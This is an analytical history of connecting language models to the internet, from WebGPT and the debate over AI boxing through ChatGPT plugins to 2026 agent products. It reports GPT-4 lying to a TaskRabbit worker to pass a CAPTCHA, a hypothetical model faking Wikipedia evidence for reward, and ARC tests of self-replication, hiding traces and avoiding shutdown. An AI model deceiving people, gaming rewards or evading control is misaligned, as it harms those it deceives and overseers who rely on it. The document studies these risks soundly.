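WebGPT used the scores in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the model browses and answers, the reward model scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A penalty discourages the model from drifting far from the behaviour it learned from people. In rejection sampling, the model answers the same question many times and the program keeps the highest-scoring answer, with no further training.

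Rejection sampling worked better than reinforcement learning. Judges preferred the best of 64 answers from the cloned model to a single answer from it 68% of the time, while they preferred the model trained by reinforcement learning to the cloned model 58% of the time. Combining the two methods added little, so the researchers left reinforcement learning out of the versions used in their main tests. In the later dispute, WebGPT's best-known critic described it as approximately "reinforcement learning on the internet". OpenAI did run that kind of training with live web access, but its best model did not depend on it.

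### Results

Nakano and colleagues compared answers from their largest model, which had 175 billion parameters and made 64 attempts per question, with answers from the contractors who had demonstrated how to use the browser. Judges preferred the model's answers 56% of the time. The lead is small, and the judgments were noisy, since two contractors comparing the same pair of answers agreed only about 73% of the time. Still, imitation alone should not take a model past 50%, so the lead suggests that the preference data helped.

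Judges also preferred the model's answers to the most popular Reddit answers 69% of the time. An earlier system's answers were preferred 23% of the time in the same kind of comparison. For this test the researchers removed the citations, which would have shown which answers were the model's, and hired new contractors who did not know the detailed grading rules. They gave the result less weight than the comparison with their own contractors, because judges have trouble checking facts without citations and people who post on that forum want a fresh, simple explanation more than a summary of existing web pages.

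The model did less well on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to test whether people and machines repeat common misconceptions. Its answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time, which beat GPT-3 but fell short of humans. The distinction matters because a model can be truthful by saying nothing. Given a prompt that encouraged caution, GPT-3 answered "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions. WebGPT nearly always tried to answer, and sometimes relied on a bad source. For example, when asked whether a wish made in a dream will come true, it replied that the power of thought can make wishes come true.

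The results therefore support the modest claim that a browser and human feedback made GPT-3 better at this kind of question. Nakano and colleagues also believed that WebGPT invented fewer facts than GPT-3. They did not test this directly, because contractors had trouble spotting subtle inventions, but they cited earlier research in which retrieval had reduced invented facts. They also warned that citations could make people trust the model too much. The training rewarded references that contractors found convincing, which encouraged the model to pick persuasive sources over representative ones. OpenAI reported early signs of this in its announcement and expected a more capable model to do it deliberately. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had worried that an oracle might choose answers for their effect on the questioner. WebGPT had a weak form of this problem, and cutting off its web access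 after training would not have removed it.

### What access OpenAI withheld

WebGPT could affect outside computers only by sending a query to Bing or following a link already on a page. It could not fill in forms, which ruled out most ways of changing a website, and it had no command for typing in an address.

WebGPT's access was narrower than the "input-only access" that Yudkowsky had considered an obvious escape route, because his version allowed arbitrary requests for web pages. WebGPT could put words of its own choosing only into search queries, which went to Microsoft. Following links still carried some risk. Although web standards treat a page request as read-only, some sites respond by logging the user out or deleting a file, as one commenter on the announcement pointed out. OpenAI conceded that the permitted actions could have side effects.

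The paper uses Wikipedia as an example to explain why the model was not allowed to fill in web forms. Suppose the model cannot find a source for a claim. If it could edit Wikipedia, it could add the claim to an article and then quote the article as a reliable reference. None of the contractors had demonstrated this, but if the model happened to do it during reinforcement learning, the high score would probably train it to do it again. This would require only a reward for well-supported answers and a way to alter the evidence, not hostility towards people or a plan to escape.

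Nakano and colleagues judged the risk from WebGPT to be very low. They noted that it could not directly take actions such as editing Wikipedia. They accepted that a sufficiently capable system could turn limited access into greater access, citing Max Harms's science fiction novel *Crystal Society* for the idea, but WebGPT seemed far too weak to do this. Their assessment therefore rests mainly on the model's weakness. Preventing the model from filling in web forms would help if it stumbled on a bad strategy, but by their own account this might not hold back a much more capable model.

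For such systems, the paper cites Bostrom and proposes that the burden of proof for the safety of web access should rise as models become more capable. Anyone who wants to give a model access should have to meet that burden during training as well as after release. The paper adds that developers could use tripwire tests to help catch a model exploiting its access early on.

The principle is sensible, but it does not specify how to measure the relevant capabilities, what evidence would be enough at each level, or who should judge that evidence. OpenAI wrote that it was working on internal safeguards but did not describe them. The paper also differs from most of the earlier literature, in which people who proposed an AI box wanted to keep a machine isolated until they were convinced it was safe. WebGPT's developers started with a connected model and promised to ask harder questions as its successors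 improved, so the connection could easily remain by default if nobody asked those questions.

### The dispute over "unboxing"

After the announcement, one forum reader asked whether OpenAI had let GPT-3 out of the box in the usual sense of the phrase. Someone answered that the company had no artificial general intelligence to let out. Another commenter concluded that organisations likely to build such a system do not practise boxing, and that people who discuss boxing should admit it.

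Hilton (2022), in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, took the concern seriously but considered the case for it weak. He argued that the more capable a model is, the less access it needs to cause harm. Only severe restrictions would therefore make much difference to safety, and these would hinder research in ways he found hard to justify. He preferred to assess the risks beforehand and monitor the model. He argued that working with connected models early would reveal problems while little was at stake and give organisations practice in dealing with them.

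He also considered a better objection, that there might be a period when AI can do serious damage but cannot yet break out of a sandbox. Isolation would work during that period, so a habit of connecting models to the web would be dangerous. Hilton did not find this persuasive but invited someone to make the argument more strongly. He did think developers should consider carefully before training models on tasks that require them to change things in the real world.

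Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, attacked this reasoning in an online exchange in August 2022. He objected to the direction of the research, which trained a model in a setting that strongly rewards acting independently and where its actions can have permanent effects. He did not think connecting GPT-3 to the internet was dangerous in itself, but he expected that WebGPT's main effect would be to lead more people to build similar systems.

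Habryka had little patience with Hilton's argument about the burden of boxing. As he read it, Hilton was admitting that even slight access would let a capable model do great harm, then concluding that OpenAI should not restrict access because doing so was inconvenient. Habryka agreed that boxing is burdensome, but he thought OpenAI's primary job was to set an example by taking obvious precautions. He also doubted that only severe restrictions help, since even a partial limit might make it harder for a model to learn how the outside world works or how to manipulate people.

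This is a fair criticism of Hilton's argument as he stated it. If capable models need less access to do harm, that could be a reason to restrict them more. It supports connecting them to the internet only if the drawbacks of severe restrictions outweigh the benefits. Hilton asserted that they did, at least for research at that time, but he estimated neither.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, was not a neutral party, since the WebGPT paper thanks him and Beth Barnes for suggesting the project. He argued that developers choose both how intelligent to make a model and how much to restrict it, and that they could get the same amount of useful work from a very intelligent model with little access or a less intelligent one with more. He would choose the less intelligent model because he thought most of the catastrophic risk came from making models smarter,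 especially if they pursued aims in ways people did not understand.

He also thought that a model capable of causing a catastrophe through the internet could probably cause one without it, because it would have many other opportunities inside the company, including any part it played in developing its successors. Isolating it could leave the laboratory with a system so dangerous that a single leak would be disastrous, while people felt reassured because it was offline. By comparison, if a successor to WebGPT learned to cheat for higher scores, researchers would learn something valuable with almost no direct harm.

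Another participant questioned whether developers face this choice, arguing that intelligence is not a single quantity and that isolation can control what a model knows. A developer might want a model that is brilliant at its task but ignorant of most things that would help it gain power. This argument has some merit, but it applies poorly to WebGPT, whose base model had already learned from a large amount of text, much of it from the web, before OpenAI gave it a browser.

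Some of the disagreement was about which risks to count. Christiano said he would view the project very differently if it accounted for more than 0.1% of the risk from OpenAI's activities. Habryka thought 1% was a more reasonable starting point, because he estimated that the project took up 4 to 5% of the company's research staff. Christiano answered that the direct danger came overwhelmingly from training smarter models and releasing models to the public. If they also counted indirect effects, such as helping OpenAI raise money, he would move towards judging the project by its share of the company's work. He conceded that WebGPT might attract more people to the field. He could imagine this making its publication harmful on balance, but did not think it did.

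Christiano also said he had told the WebGPT team early on that the case for serious risk was very weak. He believed that better arguments against the project would probably have stopped it, though he acknowledged that he knew about OpenAI's decisions only indirectly. He was less confident that the company would listen to good arguments in other cases. Together with the paper's discussion of risk, his account is decent evidence that the team considered the risks before connecting the model to the web. It is weaker evidence that a serious objection would have changed the outcome, since by his account nobody had made a convincing one.

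### Did the laboratories rely on boxing?

Habryka had also concluded, from talking to people at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, that the laboratories were counting on strategies similar to boxing. They would build capable systems that were not fully aligned, restrict what those systems could do, and use them to help with alignment research. He said several of these schemes also relied on preventing an AI from keeping long-term memories, which becomes nearly impossible if it can store information on the internet. On this view, giving models web access undermined a precaution that the companies would later need.

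Another participant flatly disagreed. He could not name anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic who seemed interested in extensive boxing, and knew of only a small minority at DeepMind. He suspected that when Habryka heard alignment proposals that Habryka thought would fail, he wrongly assumed that their supporters also expected them to fail and were relying on boxing. Habryka cited a recent post on using AI for alignment research, in which OpenAI said the systems would not need unrestricted internet access. The other participant read this as a plan to keep models offline during training so that they would turn out aligned, rather than a plan to contain a model that is already hostile.

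Habryka and his opponent were partly answering different questions. Habryka was describing what would keep people safe if the alignment methods failed, and his opponent was describing what the researchers expected to work. Both could be right, because a company can sincerely expect to produce a well-behaved model and still have only its security measures to rely on if it is wrong. Christiano also rejected confinement as the main plan. He thought developers should not build an AI unless it would be safe to leave unwatched.

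### What the participants could not yet know

Nobody in the exchange thought WebGPT itself was likely to cause a disaster, so its harmlessness would not have settled the debate. They were arguing about later systems, and several of their arguments depended on facts that were unavailable in 2022.

Habryka correctly forecast that others would follow, as developers later gave much more capable models much wider access. It is harder to say how much of this was due to WebGPT. During the exchange, a participant who had just learned of Facebook's model pointed out that OpenAI had followed another laboratory, which weakens the claim that WebGPT started the trend. Another replied that Facebook's system was much more limited because it could not issue a series of commands or click on links. Commercial demand might also have led to the same products without either paper.

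Those later developments also make Christiano's comparison hard to test. He defended giving models wider access as an alternative to making them more intelligent, but developers did both. His advice may still have been good, since a weaker connected model could be safer than a stronger isolated one, but his comparison did not cover stronger connected models.

Hilton doubted that there would be a dangerous interval, and Christiano believed that a model dangerous online would be dangerous offline too. Whether they were right depends on how capable models actually fail. In 2022 the participants had only thought experiments and a model that could not fill in a form. The breaches of 2026, in which agents reached systems they were not supposed to reach, are relevant because investigators can ask whether a tighter network boundary would have stopped them.

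By 2025 Google DeepMind was describing two lines of defence against misaligned models: training the model to behave well and putting security measures around the system. This gives restriction a larger role than Habryka's opponent had suggested, but it does not show that the company expected its training to fail. Christiano hoped that small failures would make later systems safer. That depends on whether developers who see a model misuse its access will reduce that access when a useful product needs it.

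## From ChatGPT plugins to agents that operate computers, 2023 to 2026

WebGPT was a research project, but fifteen months later OpenAI offered much the same access to paying customers of ChatGPT, its chatbot. On 23 March 2023 the company announced plugins, pieces of software that the model can call during a conversation to carry out instructions it writes. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) explained that a language model by itself can only emit text, and that some other process has to carry out any instructions the text contains.

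### What the plugins could do

OpenAI ran two of the plugins itself, a web browser and a code interpreter. The browser worked much like WebGPT's. It searched with Bing, handled pages as text and could make only GET requests, the type a browser uses to ask for a page, so it could not submit forms or perform other "transactional" operations. OpenAI said this would reduce some risks without eliminating them. The browser also ran separately from the company's other systems and did not visit websites whose owners had asked automated programs to stay away.

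The code interpreter let the model write Python programs and run them in a sandbox. A user could upload a file, ask for an analysis or a conversion to another format, and download the result. The session lasted as long as the conversation, up to a time limit, so later programs could build on earlier ones. OpenAI capped each session's computing resources and blocked the code from reaching the internet.

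Other companies built most of the remaining plugins, and these gave ChatGPT the most access to the outside world. A developer described a service in a file and listed the requests it accepted. ChatGPT showed the description to the model, which could then write a request when the conversation needed one. The first twelve developers included Expedia, Instacart, Slack and Zapier, which links applications to one another. OpenAI mentioned booking flights and ordering food as possible uses. It also published code for a retrieval plugin that organisations could use to let ChatGPT search their own documents.

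The strictest limits applied to the most general tools. A program with an open network connection can contact any server in any way, while a third-party plugin offered only the actions its developer had described. OpenAI called these plugins "a safety-first method of connecting our models to the outside world". Each plugin's safety depended on which actions its developer chose to offer.

OpenAI kept a waitlist and at first gave access only to a small number of developers and subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version.

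### Why OpenAI connected ChatGPT

OpenAI argued partly that web access would improve answers. Training data goes out of date, and a model with a browser can look up recent events and cite its sources so that users can check its answers. This had also been the reason for WebGPT. It is a good reason to let a model read web pages but not to let it order food, which OpenAI justified by the usefulness of the service.

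OpenAI also cited demand, saying that users had asked for plugins since ChatGPT's launch and that many developers were already experimenting with similar ideas. The demand turned out to be uneven. By June 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had conceded that plugins lacked product-market fit, meaning that too few people wanted them in that form. Willison, who noted the remark, used the browsing and code modes every day but had found no third-party plugin worth keeping. His was only one programmer's experience, but OpenAI retired the third-party plugins in spring 2024 and kept the browsing and code tools.

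The company's third argument was that a gradual release would let it study real use and real safety problems. Hilton had defended WebGPT in a similar way. This argument depends on the developer's willingness to change course, and the release moved quickly. In May 2023 OpenAI gave all Plus subscribers browsing and more than 70 plugins, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is finally connected to the web after huge OpenAI update*. Code Interpreter followed in July, a few days after OpenAI had switched off the browsing plugin while it looked for a way to protect publishers' content, according to Search Engine Journal (2023). So OpenAI was willing to withdraw access it had granted, though in this case because of publishers' rights rather than anything dangerous the model had done.

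Finally, OpenAI cited its safeguards. Red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, had discovered that unprotected plugins could send fraudulent emails, bypass safety restrictions, misuse information and carry out prompt injection. OpenAI said it had used these findings to restrict risky behaviour, show users when a plugin was operating, and decide on a gradual release. It gave no figures for how often the attacks still worked afterwards.

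### The test for autonomous replication

Nine days before the plugin announcement, OpenAI had released GPT-4, its most capable model at the time. The accompanying risk report, the *GPT-4 System Card*, includes a test of whether the model could survive on the internet by itself. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an outside organization founded by Paul Christiano, ran the test.

ARC placed the model in a loop that let it reason in writing, execute code and delegate work to copies of itself. The researchers wanted to know whether this program could earn money, set up copies of itself and make itself harder to stop if it ran on a rented cloud computer and started with a little money and an account with a language model provider. They tested it on smaller tasks this would involve, such as tricking a particular person with a phishing message, installing an open-source language model on a new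 server, hiding its traces and hiring people for small jobs.

In preliminary tests, ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating itself, gathering resources and avoiding shutdown. ARC had tested early versions and could not train them further for the task. The version OpenAI released was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts. A reliable judgement would require ARC to test that version with its own additional training.

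In one famous episode, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, the model said it had a vision impairment. ARC Evals, which ran the test, later published a fuller account that makes the model look less resourceful. The team's prompt had told the model to hire a human and had supplied a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card. A researcher operated the browser for it. When the model planned to give a CAPTCHA to a copy of itself, which could not have solved it either, the researcher replaced that plan with a hint to ask the worker again. The last CAPTCHA expired before the model could submit the answer. The model did come up with the lie itself. The episode is decent evidence that GPT-4 would deceive someone to finish a task,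 but poor evidence that it could have managed the task alone.

Some readers objected to the test. One forum commenter compared it to releasing a new strain of Ebola in an airport to see whether it would start a pandemic. He did not think GPT-4 was dangerous, but feared that testers would treat a dangerous successor the same way. Someone replied that a model able to manipulate ARC's staff would already have had easier targets, since it had been talking to thousands of less careful people at other companies.

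The result supports the view that GPT-4 was too weak to do much harm by itself, but it is less informative about GPT-4 with plugins. In a separate test described in OpenAI's report, a red-teamer gave the model tools for searching the chemical literature, modifying compounds and checking suppliers' catalogues. Starting from a leukaemia drug, the model found alternative compounds that were available to buy, and OpenAI acknowledged that the same method could find substitutes for dangerous substances. Later in 2023, ARC's team reported that the software around a model seemed to affect an agent's abilities significantly, and listed plugins among the developments that could make a model more capable after release.

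### The immediate criticism

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, responded within days. He agreed that plugins would be very useful, but thought OpenAI had chosen nearly the least safe option available. He read the red-teamers' findings as evidence of many problems, which OpenAI was trying to patch. He wondered how long the restriction to GET requests would last, and noted that users could already get around it by choosing a different plugin. He worried most about Zapier, because it could give the model access to a person's private accounts.

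Mowshowitz then weakened his own complaint by pointing out that developers could already connect GPT-4 to a browser or an email account. They could do this through OpenAI's programming interface, which lets outside developers send text to a model from their own software and use the reply however they like. If GPT-4 was dangerous when connected, the interface had already created that danger. OpenAI had offered such an interface since 2020, before WebGPT existed, and from then on its customers could connect a model without asking OpenAI's researchers whether that was wise.

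Mowshowitz still thought plugins added some risk. They made connections easy for people who could not program, gave developers a large audience for new ones, and encouraged bad habits. OpenAI could also train its models to use the tools well, which its customers could not do. He added this last point after a reader objected. Another commenter argued that official approval matters too, because someone who has to build the connection herself will probably ask whether it is safe, while someone who clicks a button assumes that OpenAI has already checked.

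Commenters also discussed whether safety researchers were partly to blame. One thought the researchers had convinced developers that boxing would fail and so wasn't worth trying. He also found it strange to complain that developers hadn't boxed their systems when nobody had ever told them to. "Nobody" is too strong, given *Thinking Inside the Box* and Habryka's criticism of WebGPT, but few people had pressed developers to apply the older advice to language models.

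### A timeline of access

Microsoft released a model connected to the internet to the public six weeks before OpenAI did, and the table begins with that release. Microsoft (2023) promised "better search, more complete answers" from its new Bing, which used OpenAI's technology. Bass (2023) reported that the company hoped to gain ground on Google.

| Date | Product | New action | Reason given | Earlier limit dropped |
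|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2023 | Bing Chat (Microsoft) | Answers the public's questions from live search results | Better search and fuller answers | Knowledge that ends with the training data |
| Mar 2023 | ChatGPT plugins (OpenAI) | Reads web pages, runs code, calls outside services | Better answers, demand, gradual learning, safeguards | Text as the only output |
| Jul 2023 | Code Interpreter (OpenAI) | Runs code for any Plus subscriber | Mathematics, data analysis, file conversion | The waitlist |
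| Sep 2023 | Bard extensions (Google) | Searches the user's Gmail, Docs and Drive | One answer from information in several apps | No access to private accounts |
| Oct 2024 | Computer use (Anthropic) | Reads screenshots, moves the cursor, clicks and types | General computer skills in place of a tool for each task | Only software that someone had adapted for a model |
| Nov 2024 | Model Context Protocol (Anthropic) | Links AI applications to tools and data through a shared standard | Models lacked access to the data they needed | A custom connection for each data source |
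| Jan 2025 | Operator (OpenAI) | Fills in forms and places orders in a remote browser | Models can use the same websites as people | Read-only web requests |
| Jul 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | Combines a browser, a command line and connected accounts | Completing a task from research to finished document | Separate products for browsing and for acting |
| Aug–Oct 2025 | Claude for Chrome (Anthropic), ChatGPT Atlas (OpenAI) | Acts on sites where the user is already logged in | People do much of their work in a browser | A separate browser without the user's logins |
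| Jul 2026 | ChatGPT Work (OpenAI) | Takes on office work with little supervision | Handling work in finance, data analysis and engineering | None; extends existing agents |
| Sep 2026 | Dots (OpenAI) | Stays active on a cloud computer of its own | Agents that take on continuing responsibilities | Work that ends with the task |
| Nov 2026 | ChatGPT Wallet (OpenAI) | Pays with a saved card once the user approves | Buying without re-entering card details | Payment by the user in person |
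| Dec 2026 | Dots for Plus subscribers (OpenAI) | Signs in to websites through a password manager | Errands such as bookings and groceries | Logging in by the user in person |

For 22 months after the plugin launch, OpenAI's own browsing tools only read web pages. Operator could also fill in and submit forms, which dropped the limit that WebGPT's developers had explained most carefully. It handed control back to the user whenever a site required a password or payment details.

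By the end of 2026 OpenAI had loosened both of those restrictions for dots, the agents it announced that September. Riley's *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes them as having their own cloud computers, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) presents them as agents for "ongoing responsibilities". When a dot makes a payment, it receives a substitute card number instead of the real one, according to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino version of its release notes. According to iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers*, a dot can use more than 10,000 plugins, remembers preferences from the user's past conversations and will soon have its own email address.

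Other 2026 products extended existing abilities to more sensitive settings. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT Work, an AI tool capable of handling workloads*, reported that the new agent was available on computers and phones. In August, OpenAI let ChatGPT Work and Codex search a Mac user's text messages and send new ones (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Business*, 2026). In November, it introduced agents that operate healthcare software (OpenAI, *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*).

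### The network block on executed code

OpenAI said it blocked the code interpreter's network access to keep code written by a model from having unintended effects in the real world. The company admitted that the block made the tool less useful but called it "the right initial tradeoff".

The original version of Code Interpreter had no internet access, so users had to move files in and out themselves. Its programs could use only the software packages that OpenAI had installed and the files the user had uploaded. Some users uploaded missing packages by hand, a mild version of the workarounds that Babcock and colleagues had predicted if a container was irritating to use. OpenAI kept the block on internet access when it opened Code Interpreter to all Plus subscribers.

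In November 2023 OpenAI combined browsing and code execution in one mode of ChatGPT. The code still had no internet connection, but the model could now copy a figure from a web page into a program and, in principle, put a program's result into its next search. The model could therefore pass small amounts of data between the sandbox and the internet, even though the firewall around the sandbox was intact.

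OpenAI made the larger change with Codex, where the block on internet access became a default that customers could change. When the cloud version launched in May 2025, the agent had no internet access once it had started work. In June OpenAI let users switch access on and choose which domains and request types to allow, as described earlier. ChatGPT agent, released in July, had a command line with limited network access. In September Anthropic gave Claude a sandbox that could download packages, and warned users that the feature might put their data at risk.

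OpenAI loosened the restrictions on ChatGPT's sandbox more slowly. By early 2026, ChatGPT could install packages there through an intermediary that OpenAI controlled, and could download files whose addresses had already appeared in the conversation. The programs it ran there still could not contact arbitrary servers.

AI companies therefore relaxed the block on network access first for the work that most needed a connection. A program that draws a chart from an uploaded spreadsheet rarely needs anything from outside, while a software project often cannot start without packages from other people's servers. The restriction had become a greater hindrance, which was reason enough for both changes even if no one had concluded that model-written code had become harmless.

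### Was there a rising burden of proof?

Most of the reasons in the table do not address the WebGPT paper's principle that more capable models should need stronger evidence of safety before they get web access. Better search and easier shopping are benefits that may outweigh a risk, but they are not evidence of how large the risk is.

Anthropic came closest to the principle with computer use. It assessed the model beforehand and judged that the new skill did not put the model in a higher risk category. It also kept the model off the internet while training it on simple programs such as a calculator and a text editor. Anthropic argued that it was better to introduce the skill while models were still fairly weak, so that developers would find the safety problems before the stakes rose. This argument, which is close to Hilton's, is reasonable, but it weakens as models improve. It cannot justify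 giving a much stronger successor the same access unless developers have by then solved the problems they found.

OpenAI also tied access to capability in at least one case. When it released ChatGPT agent, it took the precaution of treating the system as highly capable in biology and chemistry and turned on additional safeguards. These were aimed mainly at people who might misuse the agent to make weapons, and less at what the agent might do with its connections on its own.

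For most people, the visible safeguard is now their own approval. Before a dot pays for something, the user checks the merchant, the items and the total, then confirms with a fingerprint or face scan. This works well for preventing unwanted purchases, because users know what they meant to buy. But they can't tell whether a model of a given ability should have such access at all, which is the question the WebGPT paper raised.

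## Did competition open the box, as some predicted?

Years before anyone connected a language model to the web, several writers expected competition to defeat containment. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy wrote that the measures proposed by then seemed "too burdensome to be implemented by competitive AGI projects". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that can do most mental work at least as well as a person.

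They graded containment by how much it burdens the developer. Light containment takes about as much effort as adopting a software library. Medium containment noticeably slows the system or makes it harder to develop. Heavy containment severely limits the system's usefulness, for example by allowing an AI to answer only a few multiple-choice questions. They thought AI researchers in 2016 needed only light containment and were unlikely to adopt anything more, but that this would probably not be enough for an AI that had shown it could improve itself. They therefore wanted researchers to look for less burdensome containers.

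Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, doubted that everyone would confine their AI, because an AI that is free to act can serve its owners better. This temptation exists even without rivals, but they expected rivalry to add to it. Trading algorithms already made decisions in fractions of a second, too fast for a person to approve each one. The US military wanted the operators of robotic weapons to supervise the machine and step in if something went wrong, rather than authorise each attack. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought that autonomous systems would come to dominate any broad field with high stakes, opponents and a need for speed, because people whose opponents used such systems would have little choice but to do the same.

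Sotala later questioned the usual story, in which the developers want to keep an AI confined and the AI wants to escape. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), he listed reasons why people might release an AI voluntarily: economic benefit and competitive pressure, crime or terrorism, ethical conviction, confidence that the AI was safe, and desperation. He divided confidence into trust in the AI's values and a belief that it was too weak to do harm. The chapter he was summarising also predicted that established companies would hesitate to give AI systems control because a malfunction could cost them so much, while start-ups would take the risk and put pressure on the established companies to follow.

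### Why a system that advises becomes one that acts

The most detailed argument is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which the pseudonymous essayist Gwern first published in 2016 and has since revised. It responds to a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, to build advanced AI as a tool. A tool works out which action would best achieve some aim and displays the result, as Google Maps displays a route, while an agent also carries out the action. Karnofsky thought the tool would be far safer and still extraordinarily useful.

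Gwern's economic argument is that the better an AI tool gets, the more its owner gains by removing the person who has to approve its advice. Suppose a machine takes nine minutes to do a task and a person takes one minute to check it. Removing the person saves a tenth of the time. If a better machine needs only one minute, removing the person saves half.

The human check may also become less valuable. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of a computer, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mostly chose among moves that the program suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. He also argued that customers want results and that advice is only a substitute. People who ask for directions, for example, want to get to their destination.

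His other argument is that agents will be more intelligent as well as more useful. An agent can always choose to only give advice, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. It should often be better, because choosing what to look at is itself an action, and a learner that can choose learns faster. For example, a program might need to find the point on a line where one category gives way to another, to within a thousandth of the line's length. With randomly placed examples, it needs on the order of a thousand. If it can ask about any point, it can halve the remaining stretch each time by asking about the middle, and it needs about ten. In general, the number of examples falls from roughly 1/ε to log(1/ε), where ε is the acceptable error.

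Gwern applied the same reasoning to how long a model computes, which data it trains on, how it uses outside memory or the internet, and how engineers design it. He conceded that agents are harder to build and can need much more computing power, and that law or fear of disaster might delay them. But he thought there would always be pressure toward agents, because their users would outcompete users of tools.

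The economic argument is the stronger of the two as an argument about boxing, because most of the actions in the other argument take place inside the computer. A boxed model can still decide which examples to study or how long to think, so it could have many of an agent's advantages. Access to databases and the internet is the exception, and WebGPT's results suggest that it helps. The comparison between the best agent and the best tool also measures only performance, not the damage an agent might do, which was Karnofsky's reason for preferring a tool. One commenter who worked in high-frequency trading noted that his industry ran some of the most autonomous AI systems in use, and that firms tightly restricted what those systems could do.

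*Tools want to become agents* makes a weaker argument. If someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available, the tool is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to use it as an agent. A person who follows that advice would do so even without a competitor.

### The race of February 2023

At the launch of the new Bing, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that "a race starts today" and promised to move fast, as Stratechery reported in *New Bing, and an Interview with Kevin Scott and Sam Altman*. Google had about 93% of the world's search market. Fortune (2023) quoted Nadella as saying he hoped Google would "come out and show that they can dance" and wanted people to know that Microsoft had made it dance.

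Google announced Bard, a chatbot that would also draw on information from the web, one day before Microsoft's event. Gruber (2023) pointed out that Microsoft was letting people use its product while Google was not. The one-day gap between announcements suggests that Google was responding to Microsoft, but gaps between comparable releases were longer. OpenAI's Operator followed Anthropic's computer use by three months, and Google's Bard extensions came six months after ChatGPT plugins. Even short gaps are ambiguous, because companies working with similar technology may become able to build the same product at about the same time.

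Evidence from inside the companies is better, since staff have less reason to speak for public effect. The New York Times, in reporting carried by Communications Today, drew on internal documents and 15 current and former employees to report that ChatGPT's success had made Microsoft and Google more willing to take risks with their own ethical guidelines. Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, told colleagues in an email that worrying at that moment about things they could fix later would be an "absolutely fatal error". This is close to what the forecasters described, although it concerns caution in general and does not mention network access.

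An earlier email shows that fear of a rival also helped motivate Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. In 2019 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates about Google's lead, as Confino (2024) reported in *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*. Thurrott's *Fear of Google Pushed Microsoft to OpenAI Partnership* quotes Scott as "very, very worried" about the gap in the two companies' capacity to train models. That concern was about training, though, and a company can race to train a better model without hurrying to connect it to anything.

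Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, rejected Nadella's account. According to OnMSFT, he said that competition was nothing new, and that Google had been asking how to bring generative AI to search in a way that made sense for users. Pichai had an obvious interest in denying that a rival had hurried him, as Nadella did in claiming it. Nadella later attributed his challenge to "exuberance", as The Decoder reported in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023).

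Competition very probably made these companies release products sooner and with less caution, but it is much less clear that competition is why the products had internet access. Facebook's chatbot and WebGPT both used live search in 2021, as research projects, before there was a market to compete for. Search engines also need internet access to work, and a company with no rivals would still have connected a chatbot to the internet if it wanted the chatbot to answer questions about today's news.

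### Other explanations

User demand is the simplest alternative explanation, and some of the people most worried about AI accept it. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, a companion to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, explains that laboratories are trying to make AI act more independently because users want it and it makes business sense. Demand and competition are hard to separate, since companies compete by giving customers what they want. But if demand were enough, even a company without serious rivals would loosen its restrictions, perhaps more slowly.

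Outside developers may also have made the decision for the companies. According to one commenter, within weeks of OpenAI opening its programming interface in June 2020, somebody had connected it to a command line and tried to make the model run by itself.

The best-known program of this kind is Auto-GPT, which the game developer Toran Bruce Richards published on 30 March 2023. The user gave it a goal in ordinary language. The program prompted GPT-4 to plan a step, carried it out by searching the web, writing a file or running code, and then sent the result back to GPT-4 to get the next step. It normally waited for the user to approve each action, but the user could turn approvals off. Auto-GPT often got stuck in loops and was not much use for long tasks, but it showed that a hobbyist could build an agent from a model that OpenAI supplied only as a text generator.

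Auto-GPT appeared a week after OpenAI announced plugins, so it cannot have prompted them. The earlier experiments might have, since OpenAI mentioned that developers were already trying similar ideas. If a company believes its customers will connect the model anyway, offering an official connection with some limits can look like the cautious choice. This explanation would be more convincing if official tools had regularly copied what outsiders had built, and if companies that sold no such interface had kept their models isolated longer.

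Developers also judged that their models were too weak to be dangerous. This is the best-documented explanation for the earliest cases, because Nakano and colleagues recorded why they thought WebGPT was low-risk, and OpenAI had ARC test whether GPT-4 could survive on its own. It explains later cases less well. If weakness had been the main reason, companies should have demanded more evidence before granting access as the models improved, but they mostly granted more access. By the time it released ChatGPT agent, OpenAI was adding safeguards in case the system was dangerously capable, so it was no longer relying on weakness alone.

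Boxing also had a poor reputation among the people most likely to have demanded it. In a forum discussion after WebGPT, a newcomer asked why everyone had given up on it. He accepted that nobody could contain a superintelligence forever, but thought people could still hinder it. He wrote that the chess program Stockfish would beat him every time even without its queen, but that he could usually win if it also lost its rooks. Someone answered that the community had mostly stopped discussing boxing after Yudkowsky's games, so the laboratories felt no pressure to practise it. Another participant disagreed, saying he thought there was broad agreement that boxing would not last, but not that it was pointless in the meantime.

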